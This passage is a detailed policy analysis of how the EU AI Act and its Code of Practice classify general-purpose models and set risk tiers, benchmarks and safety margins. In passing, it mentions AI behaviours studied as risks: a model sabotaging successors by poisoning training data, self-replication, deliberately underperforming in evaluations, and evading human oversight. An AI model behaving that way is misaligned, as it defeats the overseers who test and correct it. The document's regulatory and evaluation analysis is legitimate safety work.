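To combine the results, they use principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of scores along which models differ most. They tried this on 33 models from around February 2025, using only the first four benchmarks. With each score written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the result was

*S* = 3.27*G* + 2.60*P* + 2.30*M* + 1.98*H* − 5.25,

where *G* is the score on GPQA-diamond, *P* the score on MMLU-Pro, *M* the score on MATH-level-5 and *H* the score on HumanEval.

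The weights look uneven mainly because the benchmarks vary by different amounts. Once the researchers put the benchmarks on a common scale, each contributes about a quarter, so a simple average would rank the models much the same way.

The threshold is the score of a reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o, which scores 0.99, purely as an illustration. The table shows some of their results.

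| Model | Score | At or above GPT-4o? |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 3.11 | Yes |
| o1-preview | 2.79 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.83 | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.78 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | Yes |
| Mistral Large | 0.94 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.52 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −2.66 | No |

Nine of the 33 models match or exceed GPT-4o's score. If the reference model were o1-preview, only two would. The statistics can rank the models but can't determine how far down the ranking "most advanced" extends, which Hobbhahn and colleagues leave to the regulator as a legal and political choice.

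One proposal is to test models in steps to save money. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The rest would take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with illustrative cutoffs of 40% and 45%, and only models that pass this step would take the expensive agent tests.

A faulty test run could wrongly exclude a capable model under the stepwise procedure. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, came third from last because it kept running out of space before it gave an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that this test run was broken, but R1's score of only 49.9% on MMLU-Pro would have ruled it out after the first test. A company could deliberately produce the same result to avoid the duties. To prevent this, the proposal prescribes exactly how to run each test and gives the regulator's own results precedence if they are substantially better. Hobbhahn and colleagues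 also expect companies to avoid low scores because customers would see them. This is plausible for a company that sells its model on its test scores, but less so if it can publish better results from a different setup.

They also checked whether the ranking was stable. Adding random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points to the scores hardly changed the order, nor did leaving out any one benchmark. For a legal threshold, however, it matters more whether models near the line stay on the same side. Mistral Large missed GPT-4o's score by 0.05. Given GPQA-diamond's weight, scoring 1.6 percentage points higher on that benchmark would have closed the gap. That increase is smaller than the smallest error they tested, so a company in that position would have good reason to dispute the result.

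The combined score also captures only 69% of the variation in the four benchmarks, and none of them covers hacking or biology specifically, so a model could be unusually good at something dangerous and still get an ordinary score. This may be acceptable for classification, since Article 51(1)(a) concerns advanced capabilities in general, but it is a good reason not to reuse the score as a risk indicator.

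### Counting users

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, work out how the Commission could measure reach. They count only people who interact with a model directly. They exclude people who only read an article it wrote, because otherwise the big models would reach almost every internet user.

Röttger and colleagues propose that any company that gives people access to a model should report its number of users every month, even if another company developed the model. The regulator would then add up the numbers for each model. Counting only the developer's direct customers would miss most of the users, since one customer may be an app with a million users of its own. Röttger and colleagues expect companies to start reporting once they have thousands of users, and suggest that reach should perhaps count towards systemic risk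 only when a model has millions. They leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand such reports.

Their figure may be consistent with the 10,000 business users in Annex XIII. That many business users could mean two million people if each is a firm with 200 employees, or 10,000 people if each is a self-employed translator.

It is harder to say what danger the user count is meant to indicate. Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned with bias. If a chatbot slightly favours one side of a political argument, the effect on each person is small, but across millions of people it could shift public opinion. They think such harms are less severe than the catastrophes people fear from frontier models, but almost certainly happening already. They stress that a model doesn't need to be especially capable to cause them.

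Classifying a model by its reach is difficult to reconcile with the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, yet Recital 111 expressly allows it. If the Commission designated a mediocre but very popular chatbot, its provider would have to search for systemic risks, but could argue that political bias isn't a systemic risk because much weaker models have it too. The Code wouldn't settle the argument, since the four risks that every signatory must assess don't include bias as such. Röttger and colleagues, working from the Code's third draft, also found that it put little emphasis on reach, although they thought most of its duties were general enough to cover reach.

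### Harmful tendencies as a second trigger

Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, objects that high capability is not the same as high risk. A model behind the frontier in general ability might still help someone carry out a cyberattack. Vanschoren therefore proposes two triggers for classification: advanced general capabilities, and a demonstrated propensity for specific harms. Safety benchmarks, which test directly for harmful outputs and behaviour, would supply the evidence for the second trigger.

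Testing would have two stages. Every general-purpose model would first undergo tests of general capability that need few resources, plus quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models above a minimum capability level would then undergo more demanding tests for particular systemic risks, as would models for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, whatever their general capability.

The screening doesn't quite fit the purpose of the second trigger. A model with modest general scores could still be unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon, and safety benchmarks are supposed to identify such models. But the first stage has no biology test, so this model would get the second-stage tests only if it raised concerns about manipulation or loss of control, or if its provider meant it for a sensitive use. Adding a few quick questions on biology and hacking to the first stage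 would help.

Like a refusal rate, a safety benchmark can measure safeguards more than danger. One of Vanschoren's examples, AILuminate, tests how well models resist prompts designed to draw out dangerous or illegal answers. Many models fail more than 10% of the time. If passing such a test kept a model out of the class, a company could avoid the duties by training its model to refuse. The Commission's guidelines rule out that outcome when a provider contests the compute presumption. Using a safety benchmark to add models to the class is easier to defend than using it to remove them. Vanschoren doesn't set a pass mark and describes the field as immature and lacking common standards.

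### A cheap model near the frontier

DeepSeek-V3 is more capable than its training compute would suggest. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the legal threshold. Compute used for other training and for generating synthetic data also counts, but it would have to add about twice that amount for the model to exceed the threshold. By comparison, Meta put the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold.

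DeepSeek-V3 was trained with less compute than Llama 3.1 405B but did much better on the benchmarks of Hobbhahn and colleagues, ranking fifth of 33 models while Llama ranked thirteenth. If today's rules had applied then, Llama would have been classified as a model with systemic risk unless Meta successfully contested it, but the law would not have presumed that DeepSeek-V3 belonged in that class.

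DeepSeek-V3 could still have been covered. Exceeding 10²⁵ operations is only one way to show high-impact capabilities, and a provider whose model has them must notify the Commission however little compute it used. But it is unclear whether a model in fifth place would "match" the most advanced models. DeepSeek-V3 does if the reference is GPT-4o but not if it is o1-preview, and a company has little reason to choose the stricter reading for itself. The European Commission's FAQ even calls the high-impact capabilities route to classification the "compute threshold condition", which will do little to encourage companies below the threshold to notify.

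In practice, the Commission would probably have to notice such a model and designate it. This takes time. Because DeepSeek published V3's weights, people could have downloaded the model long before any decision, and imposing duties on the developer afterwards would not get those copies back.

### A model that falls behind

Suppose the imaginary company from the hospital example releases one of the most advanced models on the market, and it breaks into 60% of the practice servers. A year later, the model still breaks into 60%, but it is no longer among the most advanced because several competitors have much better models.

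Hobbhahn and colleagues would update the benchmarks and the threshold every six months, and accept that some models would then drop out of the class. This follows from the definition of high-impact capabilities. Practical arguments also support it, since an attacker with access to a better model has less use for the old one, and the AI Office has limited staff. The European Commission has also suggested that the set of covered models may change as society adapts to more advanced AI, presumably including cases where hospitals improve their defences.

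But the model may be just as dangerous as before. If hospitals haven't improved their defences, only its rank has changed. It could even become more attractive to criminals if newer models have better safeguards, particularly if criminals can download the old one and remove whatever safeguards it had. A risk indicator would still read 60%, but under the classification indicator the company would no longer have to measure it.

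For now, the fixed compute threshold largely prevents a model from losing its systemic-risk classification when competitors overtake it. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations stays above the 10²⁵ threshold however good its competitors become, so the presumption continues to apply. Article 52 doesn't provide an obvious way to remove the classification either. Providers can request reassessment only if the Commission designated their models under Annex XIII, and a provider that notified the Commission because of its training compute is supposed to submit its arguments with the notification. The Commission must keep its list of covered models up to date, which suggests that models can leave it, but the article doesn't explain how this works for a model that has been overtaken.

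If the Commission raises the threshold or adopts a regularly updated benchmark score, it will have to decide what happens to models already classified as posing systemic risk. It could apply the new standard only to new releases, and remove that classification from an older model when its provider shows that the risk has fallen.

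## Risk tiers and acceptance criteria in the Code of Practice

A provider whose model falls under the systemic-risk rules has to decide whether the model's risks are acceptable. Providers that follow the final Code of Practice do this mainly with systemic risk tiers, levels of danger that each provider defines in its Safety and Security Framework. For cyber offence, a provider might define three tiers: the model can explain known attacks, it can break into ordinary company networks without expert help, or it can break into a well-defended power grid. The provider then tests the model to find out which tiers it has reached and decides which safeguards the model needs before release.

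Over successive drafts, risk tiers took over much of the role that systemic risk indicators had in the first. The December 2024 draft made indicators less prominent, the March 2025 draft brought them back with a definition, and the final text of July 2025 left them out.

### Tiers in the second draft

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert et al., 2024), published on 19 December, required companies to describe and justify risk tiers for every systemic risk they identified. They could define a tier by what the model can do, a harmful scenario, the expected harm, how people would use the model, or a combination of these. For each risk, at least one tier had to mark the level that the company considered unacceptable, potentially in the absence of safeguards.

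Companies also had to define their tiers, "where possible", on "a fixed and comparable scale". If two companies had both reported a model in tier 2 for cyber offence, the AI Office could then have assumed they meant roughly the same thing.

Indicators remained only in the measure on forecasting. Companies had to estimate when they would reach each new tier and describe milestones they expected to see first, "such as changes in certain quantitative indicators". For the imaginary company in the hospital example, the tier might be "can break into ordinary company networks without expert help", and the milestone might be a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of practice servers that its model breaks into. An indicator in this sense is an early warning, and the company doesn't have to strengthen its safeguards in response.

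### Performance targets for providers

The second draft also contained dozens of numerical targets, called key performance indicators (KPIs), for how well a company carried out its commitments. The table shows some of these targets for large companies.

| What the company would count | Target |
|---|---|
| Evaluations for the highest risk tier that are state of the art | 80% |
| Evaluations for lower tiers that are state of the art | 50% |
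| Evaluations with high internal and external validity | 75% |
| Evaluations for the highest tier that somebody has reproduced | 50% |
| Evaluations that come with a statement of uncertainty | 100% |
| Engineering hours spent on elicitation for the highest tier, compared with the largest non-safety project | 75% |
| Research hours spent on exploratory safety research | 10% |

Elicitation means bringing out a model's full abilities during a test. An evaluation counted as state of the art if most AI safety researchers would accept it as one of the best available, which would have been hard to establish without polling them. The chairs labelled every target "potential" and asked for feedback.

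Companies could have met several of these targets without doing better work. Suppose a company runs ten evaluations for its highest cyber tier and six of them, or 60%, are state of the art. It could raise that share by improving the other four, or by leaving three of them out of its Model Report, because the target covered only evaluations used in that report. Leaving them out would bring the share to six out of seven, or 86%, so the company would pass even though the AI Office would learn less about the model.

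Oliver, Peukert and colleagues removed all the targets from the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and told readers not to expect any in the final Code. Their usual reason was that the targets were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning companies could satisfy the wording while defeating the purpose. They gave this reason for the targets on state-of-the-art evaluations, rigour and exploratory work, among others. They thought the targets for sharing tools might also have created perverse incentives. They dropped the target for engineering hours because it didn't suit the size and structure of many companies and "would not be sufficient either".

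The drafters received 336 submissions on the second draft and credited them for many of their changes. In their notes, though, they justified removing the targets mostly with the gaming argument. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) described a more streamlined text with "refined commitments and measures" but didn't mention that the targets had been removed.

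The argument that targets invite gaming is convincing for those that count a share of evaluations. The drafters said they had sharpened the reporting duties instead, and the final Code does address the omission of weak tests. Companies must include in their Model Reports all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The case for dropping the target on uncertainty is weaker. Companies can state uncertainty badly, but it is hard to see how requiring them to state it for every result would make anything worse. The third draft still required companies to report how uncertain their evaluation results were, but the final Code lists statistical significance only as one way to show that a test is sound.

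### Indicators return for one draft

The third draft gave companies more freedom over their tiers by making tiers compulsory only for the four risks that every signatory must assess, and by removing the comparable scale. The drafters explained, correctly, that such a scale contradicted the flexibility to define tiers in different ways. Without it, tier 2 at one company may be equivalent to tier 4 at another.

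The same draft reintroduced systemic risk indicators and defined them for the first time, as "quantitative metrics to measure systemic risk and anticipate early-warning signs". Companies had to make best efforts to express their risk estimates through these indicators, at least for the four named risks, and to consider having at least one indicator for every tier. Their evaluations had to inform the indicators.

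Distinguishing indicators from tiers settled most of what the first draft had left unclear. An indicator is a quantity, and a tier is a level that the company defines in advance. The company monitors the indicator for early warning that it is approaching a tier. The drafters said they had reintroduced indicators "to facilitate the link" between estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it.

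The definition wrongly treated a capability score as an estimate of risk, but no other version of the Code explains as clearly how a test result should be used in a decision.

The final Code contains neither the term nor the definition. The second and third drafts included notes explaining the drafters' changes, but the final text has none, so it gives no reason for dropping them. Companies still have to run evaluations, analyse the risk and compare the outcome with their criteria, but they no longer have to name a quantity that connects the evaluation to the tier.

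### The final Measure 4.1

Measure 4.1 of the safety chapter by Samwald and colleagues contains the rules on tiers. A company first defines tiers for each systemic risk it has identified. For risks other than the four named ones, it may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The tiers must meet three conditions.

Risk tiers must be "defined in terms of model capabilities". A company may add propensities, risk estimates or other suitable metrics, but it can no longer define a tier by a harmful outcome alone, as both earlier drafts allowed. This particularly affects loss of control. One of the third draft's sample tiers was a model that sabotages later models by poisoning their training data, which is a behaviour rather than a capability. Under the final text, a company would have to define this tier by the model's ability to poison training data undetected, and could then add how often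 the model tries to do so.

The tiers must also be "measurable", a word that the Code doesn't define.

Finally, there must be at least one tier that the model has not reached. This replaced the requirement for an unacceptable tier, at which a company would have to stop, at least until it had good enough safeguards. Requiring an unreached tier only ensures that there is always a next level to prepare for. The company must estimate when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier its models have reached, and describe in general terms the safeguards that each tier would call for. If a model reaches the top tier, the company has to define a new one above it. A company could meet this requirement with a tier so extreme that no model will reach it for years, although the Code also requires tiers to be "appropriate".

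The company next describes how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The company in the hospital example might write that it will accept a model that can break into ordinary networks if its filters stop at least 99 of 100 attempts to get help with hacking. So whether a model that reaches a tier can be released depends on the rule the company attaches to that tier.

The company then has to justify that rule by explaining how it ensures that each risk, and "the overall systemic risk", is acceptable. If a model has a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster through each of the four named risks, and these are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. A company that accepts 1% for each risk might not accept 3.9% for the model. But this calculation needs probabilities, and capability tiers are descriptions, such as "can break into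 ordinary company networks" and "can help a beginner culture a virus", which can't be added together. The Code doesn't specify how companies should combine their tiers into one judgment.

To assess a model, the company applies its criteria with a safety margin and takes into account everything it learned in its analysis. Under Measure 4.2, it may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. It must also act if it can reasonably foresee that they will soon become unacceptable.

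CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers choose for themselves how much risk is acceptable but have to fix their criteria in advance, which it believes prevents them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. The Code makes this harder but doesn't prevent it, because companies can update their Frameworks at any time, as long as they record what they changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. For example, a company whose new model scores 70% against a threshold of 65% could raise the threshold to 75% if it could plausibly argue that, say, hospitals had improved their defences. The AI Office would see the change and could challenge it, possibly after the model had come out.

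### Measurable tiers and "moderate" risks

The Code's glossary defines "systemic risk tiers" as tiers in a company's Framework that correspond to "a certain level of systemic risk". It has no entry for "indicator" or "measurable".

On a strict reading, a tier is measurable only if it comes with a test and a number. A tier defined as "can break into ordinary company networks without expert help" would fail unless the company added a cutoff, such as success on 65% of its practice servers. On a looser reading, a tier is measurable if competent people could look at the evidence and agree on whether the model had reached it. A panel of security experts could do that without a cutoff. Under the Code, signatories are to interpret its measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. That probably rules out tiers so vague that no evidence could show whether a model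 had reached them, but it doesn't clearly require a number.

The Code requires companies to define measurable risk tiers based on capability, but it lets them describe the risk itself much less precisely. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) instead describes Measure 4.1 as requiring "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk". Measure 3.4 requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but they may do so in words, for example with a score such as "moderate" or "critical", or a combination such as "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". They may also use ranges of percentages and euros.

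A company could therefore report that its model breaks into 60% of its practice servers, that this is below the 65% threshold for its second tier, and that the risk to hospitals is "moderate". The first two statements are exact, and someone else could check them. The third is the one that matters to the hospitals, but another company might use "moderate" for a risk ten times as large.

Treating the two differently has a reasonable explanation. When the drafters narrowed the duty to forecast in the third draft, they noted feedback that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict than capabilities. Requiring a percentage for every risk might also produce numbers that nobody believes. But a company ultimately has to make a decision about risk, so precise tiers help only if it can show what level of risk each tier represents.

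The third draft dealt with this by requiring that estimates be "comparable against" the company's acceptance criteria. The final Code lacks that sentence and instead requires the decision to "take into account" the results of the analysis. A company could do that even if its tiers and its risk estimates were on scales with no fixed relation to each other. A company may also include risk estimates in the definition of a tier. For example, it could define its top tier as "can break into well-defended networks, with a risk that we estimate as critical". It is unclear whether such a tier would still be measurable.

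### The safety margin

A safety margin is the gap a company keeps between its test results and the point at which the risk would become unacceptable. The second draft of the Code called for a "considerable" margin. The third called for one that was "sufficiently wide" and preferably expressed in numbers, though the drafters acknowledged that setting margins was still a developing practice. The final Code requires a margin that is "appropriate" for the risk and gives no figures.

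The Code lists what the safety margin has to cover. The model may become more capable after the assessment. The tests may have missed some of its abilities, and similar assessments may have been wrong in the past. The safeguards may also fail, for example because users find a way around them.

In the hospital example, the model scores 60% and the threshold is 65%. Suppose that outside users, with better tools and instructions, have typically added eight points to the scores of the company's earlier models within six months of release. The company should then expect this model to reach about 68%, above the threshold. With an eight-point margin, the company would have to act at 57%, so this model would already need the stronger safeguards. Better tests before release would justify a smaller margin. The Code already requires state-of-the-art elicitation, but users have months to experiment,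 while testers may have a few weeks.

The margin for the safeguards can matter more than the margin for the evaluation score. If filters that should stop 99 of 100 harmful requests stop only 90, ten times as many get through. A company that adds eight points to its model's hacking score to allow for error, but assumes its filters work as expected, has allowed only for the smaller error.

The company has to describe its margins in its Model Report and state the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. The company in the example might state that its reasoning assumes users will add no more than eight points. If someone then publishes a method that adds fifteen, the company has to update the report.

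### When a benchmark score changes a company's duties

Under most of the Code, a benchmark score is one piece of evidence among several. It has a more direct effect under Appendix 2, which lets a company treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for a particular risk. The obvious use is for a smaller, cheaper version of a model the company has already assessed.

The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or have been through the full assessment with an acceptable result. The company must know it well, which the Code assumes for the company's own models, and have no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

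- The company doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- On relevant "light-weight benchmarks", all its scores are lower than or equal to those of the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error".
- The company knows of no difference between the models, such as weaker safeguards or a new design, that could be expected to increase the risk materially.

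A model that qualifies still needs a risk assessment and a Model Report that explains why it qualifies, but several other duties do not apply.

| Duty | For a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|
| Have independent outside experts evaluate the model for the risk | Not required |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release | Not required |
| Update the Model Report every six months, if the model is among the company's most capable | Not required if the model qualifies for every risk identified |
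| Publish a summary of the Model Report where this is needed to assess or reduce risk | Not required |

Most of these duties let people outside the company check its work, so a small difference in scores may determine whether anyone independent tests the model.

Measurement error makes the condition on scores hard to apply. Suppose the reference model answers 72% of 300 questions about software flaws correctly and the new model answers 74%. If the two results are independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about seven points in either direction, so the gap could easily be chance, but the new model could also be nine points better. To narrow the margin to two points, the company would need nearly 3,800 questions, or fewer if it compared the models question by question. The Code also tells companies to allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin". Under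 that instruction, a score of 74% on a short test shouldn't qualify, and perhaps 72% shouldn't either. But the Code lets companies disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk, so a slightly higher score doesn't automatically disqualify a model.

A benchmark can also be too easy. If the reference model breaks into all 50 practice servers, a far more capable model will get the same 100% and count as equal. Under the second draft, saturated benchmarks, on which models already score close to the maximum, did not count as state of the art. The final Code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks but omits that explanation. Even so, accepting a saturated benchmark here would defeat the purpose of the comparison.

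Small increases might also accumulate, because a similarly safe model that has completed its own assessment can apparently serve as the reference for the next one. If each new model scores one point higher and the company dismisses every increase as minor, the tenth will score ten points above the original. Appendix 2 doesn't expressly require a comparison with the first model, although a company that noticed the drift would have trouble arguing that it had no reason for concern.

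The third draft had a narrower version of the rule, which covered only models made directly from a safe reference model, for example by fine-tuning or compressing it. The reference model also had to have passed an assessment under the Code. The drafters warned that an overly broad definition of similar models could open "a big loop-hole" and asked for critical feedback. The final rule is nevertheless broader. The new model no longer has to derive from the reference model, and the reference model may be an older one that never went through the Code's assessment. The final rule is stricter in one respect, because it compares scores on benchmarks relevant to the risk, whereas the third draft compared scores on general capability. This makes it harder for a model with average general scores and unusual hacking skills to qualify.

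The cybersecurity rules include a similar comparison. The Code doesn't require a company to protect a model against theft if the model's capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense, since a thief would gain little. But the Code doesn't specify which capabilities to compare, and a model may be worse than the downloadable one at mathematics but better at biology.

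### How three developers define their biology tiers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their own risk tiers before the final Code came out. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the Code with the frameworks then in use, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All three had a tier for models that help people with limited skills or resources cause mass harm with biological weapons.

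| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the model helps | People with a basic technical background | Novices with a basic relevant background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| What the help leads to | They can make or obtain a weapon and use it | They can create a known threat | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |
| How much help counts | "Significantly" helps | "Meaningful" help compared with the tools of 2021 | Enough to cause that additional harm |
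| Numerical cutoff in the tier | None | None | None |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | A corporate governance body |

The tiers differ in what a tester would have to show. Anthropic's and OpenAI's tiers describe an ability to help somebody, so an uplift study measures them almost directly. Google DeepMind's tier depends on expected harm, so a tester would also have to estimate how many people would try to cause harm and what would happen if they succeeded.

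The Act's definition of systemic risk leaves open whether a company may measure a new model only against last year's. OpenAI avoids this problem by using a fixed 2021 baseline, so a model can't look harmless just because earlier models already provided most of the same help. But the baseline becomes more artificial every year, since fewer people work without AI.

None of the three companies could determine the tier directly from a score. They combined several kinds of evidence, which included written questions about laboratory work, tests of whether the model could troubleshoot experiments, and assessments by outside experts. Anthropic also ran uplift studies. In one, described in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored 63% on average, about 2.5 times the 25% average of those who had only the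 internet. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

OpenAI reasoned in much the same way two months later. It treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out computer tasks, as having reached its "High" tier in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Google DeepMind handles such cases by setting alert thresholds below its tiers. A model that reaches one gets closer examination and possibly early safeguards. In August 2025, it judged that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had enough technical knowledge to reach the alert threshold in this area, but did not find that the model had reached the tier itself.

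These decisions fit the Code's idea of a safety margin, because the companies acted before they had proof. They also show how much depends on judgment. A low score can be enough to conclude that the risk is low, since a model that can't answer basic questions about viruses is unlikely to guide a beginner through making one. A high score leads to further tests or precautions, and people must then judge whether "significant" help has become likely enough. Alert thresholds are the closest match to the third draft's systemic risk indicators, since they are meant to warn a company that a model is approaching a tier.

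Once a model reaches a company's highest biology tier, the Code requires the company to define a higher one. One option is a tier for models that help people create novel weapons.

Testers would find a tier for weapons that nobody has made harder to assess than one for known weapons. For known weapons, they can give beginners a known laboratory procedure and see whether the model helps them carry it out. For a new weapon, they have no correct procedure to compare the model's answers with, and trying to make the weapon would be dangerous and illegal. They have to rely on related tasks, such as difficult but harmless design problems, and on experts' opinions of what success at those tasks would mean.

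## Sorting test results by type of risk

Before a company can compare a test result with its tiers, it has to decide which systemic risk the result concerns. The simplest approach is to sort tests by subject. In the hospital example, the test on practice servers goes under cyber offence, while questions about growing viruses would go under chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. The sorted list shows which risks the company hasn't tested for.

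The AI Office has also divided some of its own work by type of risk. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender for technical help with supervising providers, with separate lots for CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation and "sociotechnical risks". The nonprofit FAR.AI leads the CBRN lot and will do red-teaming for the manipulation lot, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. The tender notice also calls for contractors to develop risk models and thresholds with the Office, and to build tests that stay private to the Commission.

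The Code has no "sociotechnical" category. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes the Code's four named risks as a compromise in a dispute over whether to focus on extreme dangers or give fundamental rights equal attention. Only the definition of harmful manipulation mentions fundamental rights, and only briefly. A test for racial discrimination therefore has no obvious place among the four risks.

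### Counting the questions in six benchmarks

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) sorted almost 195,000 benchmark questions to find out how well they cover the risks in the Code. They chose five benchmarks that leading American developers commonly reported. They also added Humanity's Last Exam, which did not appear in the company documents they reviewed, to see whether a newer benchmark covered the risks better.

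| Benchmark | Questions | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 115,700 | School, university and professional exams |
| BBQ | 58,492 | Social stereotypes |
| CommonsenseQA | 10,962 | Everyday reasoning |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | Reasoning tasks that earlier models found difficult |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | Expert-level academic questions |
| TruthfulQA | 790 | Common misconceptions |

In the first of two sorting steps, a language model labelled each question with the capabilities and propensities that it tests. A question could have several labels. An appendix to the Code's safety chapter lists 14 capabilities and 10 propensities as possible sources of systemic risk. Prandi and colleagues used 13 capabilities and 9 propensities. Their list lacks the capability to infringe fundamental rights persistently and seriously, and it merges two kinds of misalignment into one propensity.

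To check the labels, experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand, and Prandi and colleagues compared three language models with them. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases in which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share in which they would agree by luck. A kappa of 0 is no better than luck and 1 is perfect agreement, so these are good results.

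But they mostly reflect common labels. In the full set, the model found 17 questions on CBRN capabilities and 31 on offensive hacking. At those rates, a sample of 597 would contain about 0.05 CBRN questions and 0.1 hacking questions, so the experts probably saw neither kind. The check therefore can't show how many such questions the model missed. MMLU has whole subjects on virology and computer security, and whether a question in them tests something dangerous is often a matter of judgment.

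In the second step, experts decided which labels belong to each of the four risks, because the Code doesn't link them. The table shows the result, with the most common label for each risk and the label that seems closest to that risk.

| Risk | Questions | Share | Most common label | Closest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | Tendency to hallucinate (104,640) | Ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive (642) |
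| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | Tendency to use abilities harmfully (1,857) | CBRN capabilities (17) |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | Lawlessness (1,353) | Offensive cyber capabilities (31) |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | Misalignment (813) | Ability to evade human oversight (0) |

Loss of control has the lowest share, and even that overstates how well the questions cover this risk. Of its 844 questions, 813 are labelled "misalignment", and most of those are MMLU exam questions about ethical theories. A model that answers these correctly may still lie. The other 31 concern self-reasoning, power-seeking and autonomy. The labelling model found no questions on whether an AI can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research.

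### How much the shares depend on the sorting

The figure for loss of control changes a lot under other reasonable ways of sorting. The Code's definition of this risk mentions deception, but Prandi and colleagues counted the ability to "manipulate, persuade, or deceive" only under harmful manipulation. Adding those 642 questions would bring loss of control to 1,486, or 0.8% of the total. Leaving out everything labelled "misalignment" would reduce it to 31, or 0.02%. Both figures are small enough to support the main conclusion.

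The figure for harmful manipulation is much less reliable. Prandi and colleagues conclude that the industry is well equipped to measure misinformation and stereotyping, which may be true, but neither is the same as harmful manipulation. Most of the "hallucination" questions came from MMLU, because a wrong answer to a factual question counted as a hallucination, even though such an error doesn't manipulate anyone. Another 56,249 questions, nearly all from BBQ, concern discriminatory bias. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive, so on a narrow reading this risk is hardly better covered than loss of control. The totals also count labels rather than questions, so a question with two relevant labels can count twice.

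Some labels look wrong. The model labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use abilities harmfully. It is hard to believe that three quarters of a set of academic questions measure this, though Prandi and colleagues take the result as a sign that the benchmark is forward-looking. These questions account for more than half of the apparent coverage of CBRN risks.

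The size of the benchmarks also affects the shares. MMLU itself has only about 16,000 questions. The total of 115,700 matches the public download, which also includes almost 100,000 practice questions from other datasets. Prandi and colleagues partly correct for size by also calculating the shares within each benchmark and averaging them. By that measure, hallucination accounts for 61.6% and CBRN capabilities for 0.004%.

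A count like this can show that a large body of test material contains almost nothing on a subject, which is useful to know if companies rely on that material. But it gives every item equal weight, so an agent task in which a model spends ten hours trying to break into a server would count the same as one multiple-choice question. Fifty well-designed practice servers would probably be better evidence about cyber offence than all 1,595 questions that Prandi and colleagues classified under it.

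The count also can't show that tests for a risk don't exist. Prandi and colleagues list SecureBio, a set of biosecurity tests, among the benchmarks that OpenAI and Anthropic reported, but they didn't include it in the six. They left out benchmarks that measure only technical performance, such as coding accuracy, but SecureBio hardly fits that description. The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether models can replicate themselves and whether they deliberately underperform in evaluations, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

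Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also use specialised and often confidential tests, but reply that these are not part of a standard, public system of accountability. This is a fair point about what outsiders can check, though a company may show its confidential results to the AI Office. Prandi and colleagues recommend that regulators also look at evidence such as red-teaming, and that researchers build either one benchmark around the Code's list or several specialised ones for the biggest gaps. Specialised benchmarks seem the better choice, since a single balanced one would encourage people to keep counting questions.

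### From categories to grades

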